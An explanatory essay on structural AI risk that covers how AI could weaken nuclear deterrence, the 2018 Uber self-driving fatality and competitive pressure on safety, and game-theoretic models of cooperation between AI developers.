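AI can contribute to a harm without being directly involved when it happens. A nuclear war that begins because one side fears its missiles could be destroyed might involve no autonomous weapons. A list of AI malfunctions and misuse would omit such a war.

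In the other direction, structure affects AI when existing pressures lead people to build or use it in dangerous ways. The resulting harm may look like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car whose engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Their military example comes from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He was well aware of the accident risks, and thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

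In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described the same pressure more generally. Technology merely opens a door, he said, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose ground. The two directions can therefore reinforce each other. If AI makes speed decisive in war, it changes the structure, and the new structure gives every military a reason to hand more decisions to AI.

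Harms from AI's effect on structure can fall outside both old categories, but most harms from structure's effect on AI still fit one of them. For those, the structural perspective adds an explanation of why they happened. Someone could accept the structural explanation of the Uber crash and still call it an accident, which is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model. The case that AI risk needs a third perspective because the two categories leave out whole kinds of harm therefore rests mainly on the nuclear, cyber and economic examples, which were the more speculative ones in 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that it remained to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario was.

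### The two recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy. People concerned with misuse were already learning from fields such as biotechnology, and people concerned with accidents looked to machine learning researchers. But scholars of war, segregation or climate change study bad outcomes that perhaps nobody wanted. Few of them outside economics had paid much attention to AI, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more such experts and more demand for them. These experts would also have to work closely with technical people to judge what the systems do.

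The 1914 example supports this recommendation, but it also suggests that social scientists may be better at finding structural causes than at saying what to do about them. Historians have studied the causes of the war for a century, and we can see from their work that the railway story is too simple, but they still don't agree. Jervis found it discouraging that "we cannot tell leaders what they should have done" to avoid the war.

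The other recommendation was to spend more time on norms and institutions that would bind many companies or countries at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of checking compliance, and the political means to punish violators. Within a country, regulators and courts can do much of this, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Countries, however, have no authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted the work to start while relations were fairly calm, so that governments in a crisis wouldn't have to argue about how to hold the discussion as well as what to do.

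Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two precedents are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. In the 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. Strong defences could have threatened deterrence, because a country that expected to shoot down most of the retaliation would have less to fear from striking first. The United States withdrew in 2002, which fits their caveat that such arrangements worked "at least for a while". The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

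Both precedents show that rivals can agree to limit a technology when each gains from the agreement. They don't show how often this works, since the article doesn't count the attempts that failed. They may also have been easier cases than AI. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites, which are hard to hide, and the ozone agreement covered specific chemicals for which industry could develop substitutes. Dafoe had written the year before that compliance with an AI agreement would be hard to verify.

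Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a stronger claim than "complement" suggests. When a situation encourages risky action, they wrote, changing structure is "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction". Their test doesn't establish this. It can show that changing one agent would achieve little, but changing the structure might also achieve little, or be impossible. For example, ski resorts can't flatten a mountain, so they reduce avalanche risk by closing runs and setting off small avalanches while nobody is below.

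Suppose that competition is the main cause of a 10% risk of disaster. A treaty would halve the risk but has only a 5% chance of being signed, while a technical fix would certainly remove a tenth of the risk. The treaty would reduce the expected risk by 0.25 percentage points and the fix by 1 point, even though the fix does nothing about competition. If the treaty had a 30% chance of being signed, it would reduce the expected risk by 1.5 points and become the better choice. An analyst can't compare the two just by knowing which cause is structural, and needs to estimate what each effort could achieve.

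Dafoe's later work acknowledges the difficulty. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as "much harder for an AI developer to address", because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, and leave them out of their technical plan. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that a system may counteract people's efforts with equal force, so reformers should look for places where effort has a lasting effect. He also thought that much depends on the ideas and character of key individuals at pivotal moments, which was one reason he joined Google DeepMind to advise its leaders.

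## How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without failing or being misused

The weakening of nuclear deterrence is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example of a harm that is neither an accident nor misuse. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI helps one state find another's weapons, both may feel pressure to act early in a crisis.

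Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describe an American project of the late 1980s that aimed to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing the Soviet Union's mobile missiles. The AI of the time struggled with such tasks, but Geist and Lohn thought that even gradual improvement in newer methods might make the goal practical.

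### Silos, mobile missiles and submarines

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, by moving and hiding them, or by having too many for an enemy to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that accurate warheads were making silos vulnerable and better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, while arms reductions had left fewer weapons to destroy. ("Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) They based their argument on unclassified models of nuclear strikes and a geographical analysis of modern sensor coverage.

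*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a short account from the Belfer Center, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate.

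Aiming two warheads at one silo used to be a problem because a near miss by the first could destroy or deflect the second. Ludvik (2017), who reviewed Lieber and Press's work in *Article Review 88*, explains that accuracy removes this problem. If every warhead that arrives hits its target, the attacker needs the second only when the first has failed in flight. Accurate attackers can also use smaller bombs and detonate them high enough to avoid fallout, which would kill far fewer civilians.

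AI had little to do with these gains, which came from better missile guidance and better ways to fix a submarine's position. It matters more to the search for hidden weapons. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail, and to destroy them an attacker has to:

- watch large areas with satellites, drones and ground sensors, which produce more images and signals than people can examine;
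- recognise a launcher among ordinary trucks and decoys;
- combine sightings from different sensors to work out where each launcher has gone;
- send the position to a weapon before the launcher moves again.

Machine learning could help with all of this, especially with recognising launchers and combining data. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press thought the United States could now hunt for such missiles with much better radar satellites, drones and data links.

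Submarines hide in a much larger space, but following one may be easier than finding it. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, considers AI-steered vessels that would trail missile submarines. Such a vessel could cause alarm without attacking anything, because the submarine's government would know that its position was no longer secret.

Even if all its missiles survived, a state could lose its ability to retaliate if an attacker killed the leaders who can order a launch, or cut off their communications. Mobile command posts are vulnerable to the same kind of tracking as mobile missiles.

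### When striking first looks better

A small model with made-up numbers shows how exposed weapons could tempt a government that would rather have peace into striking first. Suppose a full nuclear strike does the victim L = 100 units of harm. Striking first brings the attacker a further C = 20 units of harm, from things like blame and the loss of allies. A first strike removes a share p of the rival's retaliation, and the government puts the probability that the rival will strike first at q.

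If the government waits, its expected cost is qL. If it strikes, it suffers the remaining retaliation plus the further cost, or (1 − p)L + C. Striking looks better when

q > (1 − p) + C/L.

| Share of retaliation removed (p) | Cost of striking first | Striking looks better if q is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 115 | never |
| 0.2 | 100 | never |
| 0.4 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.4 |
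| 0.95 | 25 | 0.25 |

At p = 0.05, even a government that was certain of an attack would do better to wait, because it would expect to lose 115 by striking and 100 by waiting. At p = 0.6, a government that puts the chance of an attack at 70% expects to lose 60 by striking and 70 by waiting. A purely defensive state might therefore strike to reduce its expected loss, even though it has nothing to gain from either choice.

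Now suppose that both states have p = 0.6. Each prefers to wait if it trusts the other to wait, since it loses nothing if peace holds. But each also knows that the other will strike if it becomes frightened enough, so one side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. Unlike the camera makers, who each saved money by skipping precautions whatever the others did, a state that is confident of its rival's restraint does best by holding back too. Reassurance could therefore prevent the war without loss to either state, but a leader's calm helps only if the other state knows about it.

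The model allows only war or waiting, but a frightened government could also disperse its launchers, negotiate or give in. It takes q as given, though in a real crisis q would depend on alerts, intelligence and what each side thinks the other believes. Real leaders would also have only a rough idea of p.

The model also explains the weaker state's behaviour badly. If that state could destroy only 5% of its rival's weapons, the formula implies that it should never strike first, however exposed its own arsenal is, because it would suffer nearly full retaliation. To explain why it might use its weapons before losing them, we have to add a benefit from early use, such as a chance of shocking the enemy into halting an invasion.

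Damage is also unlikely to fall in proportion to the weapons destroyed. If a state has 20 launchers and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker destroys all of them only 36% of the time. Otherwise at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. Suppose the surviving 5% of an arsenal could do half the damage of a full strike. The loss from striking first would then be 70 instead of 25, and q would have to exceed 0.7 instead of 0.25. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

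### Finding a launcher and hitting it

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, to consider how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The participants included AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials. They seemed to agree that advanced AI could increase the risk of nuclear war, but not about how or why. Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps:

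- "Complacents" thought the hard tasks, such as telling launchers from decoys, would defeat AI even in 2040.
- "Alarmists" thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or would at least frighten rivals into believing so.
- "Subversionists" stressed that an enemy could trick the AI, for example by corrupting its training data or manipulating what its sensors pick up.

At the San Francisco workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent machine learning researcher, disagreed because its members thought states could hide their launchers by exploiting weaknesses common to most learning systems.

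These are opinions from small groups, and Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers who attended were more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. AI has improved a great deal since 2017, which weakens the complacent view about object recognition. This progress does less to answer the complaint about missing data, because no program can recognise a launcher that no sensor has detected.

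The study's most concrete evidence comes from an earlier RAND model of attacks on mobile missiles. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can move before a weapon arrives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a launcher can drive at 30 km/h in any direction and a warhead destroys everything within 3 km. After a ten-minute flight, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of 79 square kilometres. Each warhead covers 28 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least three, and in practice more because the circles overlap. One warhead is enough if the flight takes two minutes, but if it takes thirty, the area grows to 707 square kilometres and the minimum to 25 warheads.

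RAND's model gives similar results for real weapons. If the flight takes ten minutes, the attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads for each launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from nearby, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. So AI can raise p a lot only if the attacker also has many warheads to spare or has moved its weapons close to the launchers.

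Moving strike forces closer to another state's borders is dangerous. Geist and Lohn expected the attacker's opportunities to last only minutes, which would pressure it to act quickly. The other state would see the forces gathering and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. This could start a war "that neither side intended".

Geist and Lohn also thought that a tracking system that nearly works "might be even more dangerous than one that already works". Leaders decide whether to strike based on their estimate of p. Overestimating the system may lead a rival to panic or its owner to gamble. If the system is still improving, the rival also has a reason to act before it gets better.

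They saw signs that such fears were already affecting Russia. It had once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but by 2018 it was investing in them again, apparently because it worried about American threats to the mobile force. A missile in a silo would probably not survive a first strike, so Russia's leaders would have to launch it while the attack was under way. That would leave them little time to discover that a warning was false. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack.

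If a false alarm of this kind led to war, investigators might well call it an accident, even though fear of American tracking would have been one reason Russia's leaders had only minutes to check it. They could have that fear even if no AI system could do the tracking.

### How well the weapons can still hide

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can expose a large arsenal. Lieber and Press's analysis of roads covers North Korea, and as Ludvik points out, they admit in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to much bigger countries like Russia and China. Their evidence about submarines comes from the Cold War, because current capabilities are secret. According to the Belfer Center account, the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during that war, but it is much less clear how vulnerable submarines are now.

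Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in the exchange *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were at risk. Cote (2019) pointed out that there have always been periods when people feared or hoped that some new technology would make the oceans transparent, and he considered the latest fears "unfounded, at least from a US perspective".

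This qualification matters because the argument holds even if only one government is afraid. If American submarines are safe and Chinese submarines are not, Beijing is under pressure. Cote thought the two countries were heading towards more vigorous competition in the Western Pacific. American confidence could make things worse if it discouraged Washington from taking Chinese fears seriously.

A state whose mobile missiles are being tracked can also respond. Participants in RAND's workshop with officials suggested attacking the sensors and communications that a tracking system depends on, instead of the AI. The state might also add decoys or learn how to make the software misidentify its launchers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so we shouldn't project better sensors while assuming that the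 launchers stay the same.

But countermeasures reassure a state only if it believes they work, and it can't fully test them against an enemy's secret system. Countermeasures can also encourage attack. Geist and Lohn gave the example of a state that thinks it can fool its enemy's AI into treating incoming missiles as harmless. Such a state would have less reason to fear retaliation and might be more willing to strike first.

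Ludvik raised a broader objection from history. Small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable, and stronger enemies have considered destroying them, but no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in a strike on the arsenal. He credits this above all to the small power's conventional forces, but also to alliances, norms and geography. In the model, these would all raise C or give the government better options than war.

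The record is reassuring, but it covers few crises, and the same technology might weaken some of these restraints. Ludvik found that governments considering such strikes tended to prefer conventional weapons. If accurate conventional missiles can now destroy the targets, or small nuclear ones can do so without fallout, a first strike may seem less unthinkable. In the model, lowering C from 20 to 5 reduces the threshold at p = 0.6 from 0.6 to 0.45, even if tracking does not improve.

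Lieber and Press think the most powerful countries can still protect their weapons, while weaker ones will struggle. If so, the danger is greatest between unequal rivals, where the two-state model with equal values of p is also least accurate.

### Doubt inside the command system

A government also has to trust the computers that would warn it of an attack and carry its orders. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019), a chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examines effects of AI that are less direct than helping to launch missiles. A nuclear command system must always let authorised people detect a threat and respond, and must never let anyone else launch. Its supporting systems, such as communications satellites and planning simulators, usually have weaker protection than the command system.

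In one scenario, a country wants to be able to monitor or disrupt its rival's nuclear systems. It uses machine learning to search procurement and budget records for clues about the rival's hardware and software. It then automates the search for flaws in that software and disguises its traffic so the rival doesn't notice the intrusion. Intelligence agencies could already do each of these things, but AI would make them cheaper and harder to trace, so attacks that had been too expensive might become practical.

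The structural part of Avin and Amadae's argument concerns what happens before any sabotage. They worried that governments would no longer know whether their own systems worked. A government might make reckless threats because it wrongly trusted a damaged system, or decide to strike before it lost control because it wrongly distrusted a sound one. The attacks themselves count as misuse or failure, since a hostile state that sabotages a command system is misusing AI, at least from the victim's point of view, and a satellite program that an enemy tricks has failed.

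States could also misjudge attacks on satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might disable one to win a conventional battle, perhaps without knowing that it also carries messages for nuclear forces. The victim could reasonably interpret the attack as an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces.

This is a nuclear version of a problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised about cyber operations. A state that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, which scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma.

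An intrusion should be less alarming when harmless ones are common. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that its rival is planning an attack, and that a rival planning one would break into its systems 90% of the time. If a peaceful rival would break in only 10% of the time, finding an intruder should raise the estimate to about 16%. If a peaceful rival would also break in 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 2%. So if AI makes spying easy and universal, each discovery should be weaker evidence of a planned attack. But many more intruders would be in a position to do damage, and a government that knew this would have less reason to trust its systems.

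### Offence, defence and scale

Some theorists regard nuclear weapons as the ultimate defensive weapon because they guarantee retaliation. *Swords and Shields*, an analysis of autonomous weapons, points out that on this view, any technology that weakens the guarantee favours the offence. But it doesn't follow that AI will keep favouring the offence as both sides get more of it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They measured the balance as D/A, where D is the defender's investment and A is the smallest investment that would give the attacker a given level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. They argued that the ratio can change with the amounts invested. Earlier writers had often treated it as fixed, so that if $3 million of offence just beats $1 million of defence,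 $6 million should just beat $2 million.

They gave the example of a border wall. A wall that covers half the border does little good, because attackers can go round it. Covering the whole border costs twice as much but protects far more than twice as well. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first, because the extra resources let them find more gaps. It helps defenders later, once they have closed nearly all the gaps.

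A simple example (not theirs) shows the pattern for software. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance x of finding any given one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰.

| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
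| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for both sides could thus make networks much less safe for a while and then much safer. The later improvement depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds. If it installs only 80% of its repairs, the last figure in the table rises from 9% to 90%. Nuclear command systems may be slow to repair, because operators can't casually change software that has to work at every moment.

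The hunt for missiles may not follow the same course. Complete coverage helps the defender at a border wall, but it helps the attacker in a missile hunt, since launchers run out of places to hide once sensors watch every road. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that missile defence probably doesn't meet the conditions for their pattern, though defence against drone swarms might.

In 2025, experts still disagreed about whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argued that AI had traditionally helped defenders, for example by responding to attacks in real time, but that new developments might help attackers more, partly because the most capable models were becoming more expensive to run. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Attackers need only one success and can choose their moment,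 but attacks take time and risk escalation. That risk should matter most to an attacker targeting a nuclear power, provided the attacker knows what it has broken into.

### Stabilising uses and possible agreements

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. More reliable early warning would reduce the chance of another false alarm like the one in 1983, and would give leaders less reason to launch on weak evidence. Geist and Lohn thought that better intelligence might reassure states that nobody was secretly preparing an attack. States with less to fear could keep smaller arsenals, which would reassure their rivals.

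This would require rather fortunate conditions. All the states involved would need similarly good intelligence, since a state that fell behind would feel more exposed than before, and none could be planning aggression. Their confidence in the systems would also have to be justified. The workshop participants expected the most dangerous period to come just after AI created a new capability, before anyone understood its limits.

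According to an analysis on the defence website War on the Rocks, AI and autonomy might strengthen second-strike forces directly. One example is Russia's planned nuclear-powered underwater drone, which would steer itself past American defences. But making a state's retaliation more secure doesn't necessarily make its rival feel safer. Geist and Lohn thought Russia probably meant the drone as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw a doomsday weapon.

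*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) counts a use of AI within nuclear forces as lower-risk if, among other things, the stakes are minimal, people have time to review the results and operators can isolate the system when it fails. It adds that AI could strengthen human control over the weapons in some contexts. But time for review and safe failure aren't enough to make a program that helps find a rival's launchers lower-risk, because the rival fears that the program will succeed.

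Official commitments have the same gap. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the danger that a machine launches a missile by mistake, but not the scenario that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in which a human president gives the order for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

People who accept the structural diagnosis can still disagree about the remedy. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal. They argued that the country will develop better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, so restraint would bring little benefit. They acknowledged that improving these capabilities could provoke arms races, but thought it might also deter enemies and limit the damage if war came. In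 the model, though, raising America's p gives its rivals more reason to expect an American strike.

Avin and Amadae wanted nuclear states to keep machine learning out of their command systems and agree not to conduct cyber operations against each other's command systems. They suggested sharing defensive methods with rivals, since the United States could lose the most if Russia's command system malfunctioned. They doubted that threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks would help, because it is hard to tell who is responsible for a cyberattack, and blaming the wrong state could start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

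Geist and Lohn propose that if an attacker has to be close to mobile missile launchers to hunt them, states could agree to keep suitable weapons a certain distance from each other's launchers. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine any software, because they could check aircraft and missile bases, which are easier to observe than algorithms. The agreement would be harder to apply to submarines, which don't have fixed patrol areas on a map that both sides can see, and to weapons that a country also wants nearby for conventional defence.

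## How competition leads to hasty deployment

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself with Uber's software while an operator sat behind the wheel. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed the crash partly on competition.

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking, but that Uber's engineers had turned this feature off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

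Zwetsloot and Dafoe had to rely on early findings and press reports. Nine months after their article, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report on the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a more complicated account, in which limited software, an inattentive operator and a careless company all contributed.

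### Two braking systems

The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, and neither was fully available. Volvo had fitted one at the factory, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

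Uber's own system could brake, but with restrictions. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe. When MIT Technology Review reported the NTSB's preliminary findings in 2018, it wrote simply that Uber had disabled emergency braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

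The software was also slow to detect the danger. Radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

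Braking at that moment might not have saved her. The car was about 22 metres away, and Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, which it had to build up to gradually. A rough calculation with these limits gives an impact speed of about 35 mph without the one-second delay, compared with the actual 39 mph.

Volvo's system would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right that emergency braking could have prevented the crash. But Volvo's system was the most likely to have prevented it, and the recorded reason for disabling that system is technical incompatibility, not concern that the ride would make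 a bad impression.

### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The investigators also explained that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they watch a system less closely the more rarely it fails. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it seldom checked its videos. If we apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent, a more attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but replacing her might have done little to reduce the chance of a similar crash in Uber's fleet.

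Much of the blame belongs to Uber. Its self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. The unit's head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB traced Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators to an "inadequate safety culture".

The clearest sign of haste is that Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events, and now one person did both. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the smaller crew allowed it to run more test cars. This is a safety-performance trade-off, though Uber didn't describe it as one. The extra testing meant that each car had no second person to notice a pedestrian, or to notice if the operator was looking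 at a phone.

Regulators did little to discourage such decisions. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing cars with someone inside. Federal regulators asked only for voluntary safety reports. By late 2019 they had received 16, while California alone had given testing permits to 62 developers. The NTSB found that Arizona's weak oversight contributed to the crash. This finding supports a structural reading, because lax rules affect how every developer behaves.

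However, none of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions career or market pressure, and the evidence for it comes from journalists. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cited employees and documents claiming that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to ride in one of the cars around April. Business Insider also relayed reports that the cars had trouble reaching a goal of 13 miles per operator intervention. In California in 2017, Uber's competitor Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention, and General Motors, another competitor, more than 1,200. According to Business Insider's longer investigation, insiders also blamed the braking decision on chaos within the organisation.

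These reports are plausible. The NTSB's silence doesn't refute them, since the agency focused on how Uber managed safety, not on why Uber managed it badly. But the reports rely heavily on unnamed employees, some of whom may have wanted to blame their managers, and they describe impressing Khosrowshahi as only part of the motive.

The Uber case also involves two different pressures. Uber would have competed with Waymo whoever ran the company, but Khosrowshahi could have removed much of the career pressure around his planned ride by postponing it. The career pressure therefore depended partly on one powerful person, and an agent-centric account can include him.

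Competition can be especially harmful when companies compete on a number that outsiders can see. The NTSB mentions a criticism of California's requirement that developers report how often their systems disengage and hand back control. A developer can improve its figure by letting the system continue in situations where it would previously have disengaged. False alarms are similarly visible. Passengers notice every needless stop, while missed pedestrians are rare, so an engineer preparing a demonstration has a reason to reduce false alarms even if this makes a fatal mistake somewhat more likely.

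When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, drove at no more than 25 mph and kept Volvo's braking system on. Engineers from Uber and Volvo had solved the radar problem within nine months. So a single company could take more care while still facing competition. But Uber's incentives had also changed, since Arizona had suspended its tests and another death might have ended the programme.

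The crash is a good example of a company giving up safety for speed, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry between companies was the reason.

### When caution pays

Businesses compete in nearly every industry, and most don't sell products they expect to kill people. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield tried to explain why AI might be different. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

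Companies usually have selfish reasons to be careful. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that hurts people may lose its reputation, have to pay compensation, or face fines and stricter rules. If customers and companies both had perfect information and the company bore the full cost of the harm it caused, it would spend the right amount on safety even if it didn't care about the public.

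Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies had the same incentives, but weaker ones. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex AI system is, and even its developers may struggle to predict how it will fail. Regulators who lack this information may be too strict or too lenient, and companies can often move to another country if they dislike the rules. Victims can't collect more compensation than a company and its insurers can pay, so the company has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times as large.

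AI systems also often harm people who didn't buy them. If a court buys a biased program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer. Herzberg was not Uber's customer either. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its automated test cars in November 2017, so by the time of the crash there were no riders whose complaints or lost business could make it more careful. It still had to worry about lawsuits and its reputation, but Arizona's rules added very little pressure.

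Competition makes these weak incentives matter more. If finishing earlier brings a greater reward, companies may cut safety work to keep up with one another, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Askell and colleagues added that this could continue until winning was barely worthwhile, even with all the advantages of being first.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers had together raised the "bottom" to a level of safety most people accept. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly where institutions haven't yet adapted to the technology.

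The argument also assumes that being first is an advantage, which may not be true. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits of entering later often outweigh those of being first. They presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

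### How penalties and trust work together

To show what might persuade companies to be careful, Askell and colleagues considered two companies that each choose between developing responsibly and cutting corners. Let a be a company's payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both cut corners. If the company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful, then being careful pays when

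pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Under this inequality, any of five changes makes care more attractive to a company: it becomes more confident that its rival will be careful (a higher p), gains more when both are careful (a higher a), loses less when it is careful but its rival is not (a higher b), gains less from being careless when its rival is careful (a lower c), or suffers more when both are careless (a lower d).

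Some made-up numbers show that trust alone may not be enough. Let a = 6, b = 0, c = 7 and d = 2. Both companies would prefer 6 each to 2 each, but cutting corners pays 2 more if the rival cuts corners and 1 more if the rival is careful. So even a company that trusts its rival completely has a reason to exploit it. Now suppose that a court or regulator imposes a penalty on any company that cuts corners, which lowers c and d by the same amount:

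| Penalty for cutting corners | Being careful pays if the rival will be careful with a probability above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | never pays |
| 1 | never pays |
| 1.25 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1.75 | 25% |
| 2.5 | always pays |

A penalty of 1 has no effect, and a penalty of 2.5 makes trust unnecessary. Between the two, regulation and trust can substitute for each other. With a penalty of 1.5, two companies that each think the other is 60% likely to be careful will both be careful, but if each puts the chance at 40%, both will cut corners. In this range, better information about a rival's safety work could change what a company does even if the law stayed the same.

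Askell and colleagues recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They also noted that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its programme and punish violations.

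Askell and colleagues recognised that the model leaves out some important difficulties. Real companies can be more or less careful, may cut corners without realising it, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. But they also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation, and they employ people who care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies cared only about money as a kind of worst case, but warned that treating companies this way could help make the assumption true.

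### Does the harm have to fall on others?

In a 2020 essay about AI governance, Dafoe argued that intense competition leads people to cut corners on safety and can erode other values in the same way. A reader questioned in the comments whether competition is the problem at all if customers will pay for safety, pointing out that companies selling cars and baby products compete partly by advertising how safe their products are.

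The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought externalities were the real cause. If an unsafe AI system endangered only its developers and customers, they would have every reason to avoid the danger, and AI safety wouldn't be much of a problem.

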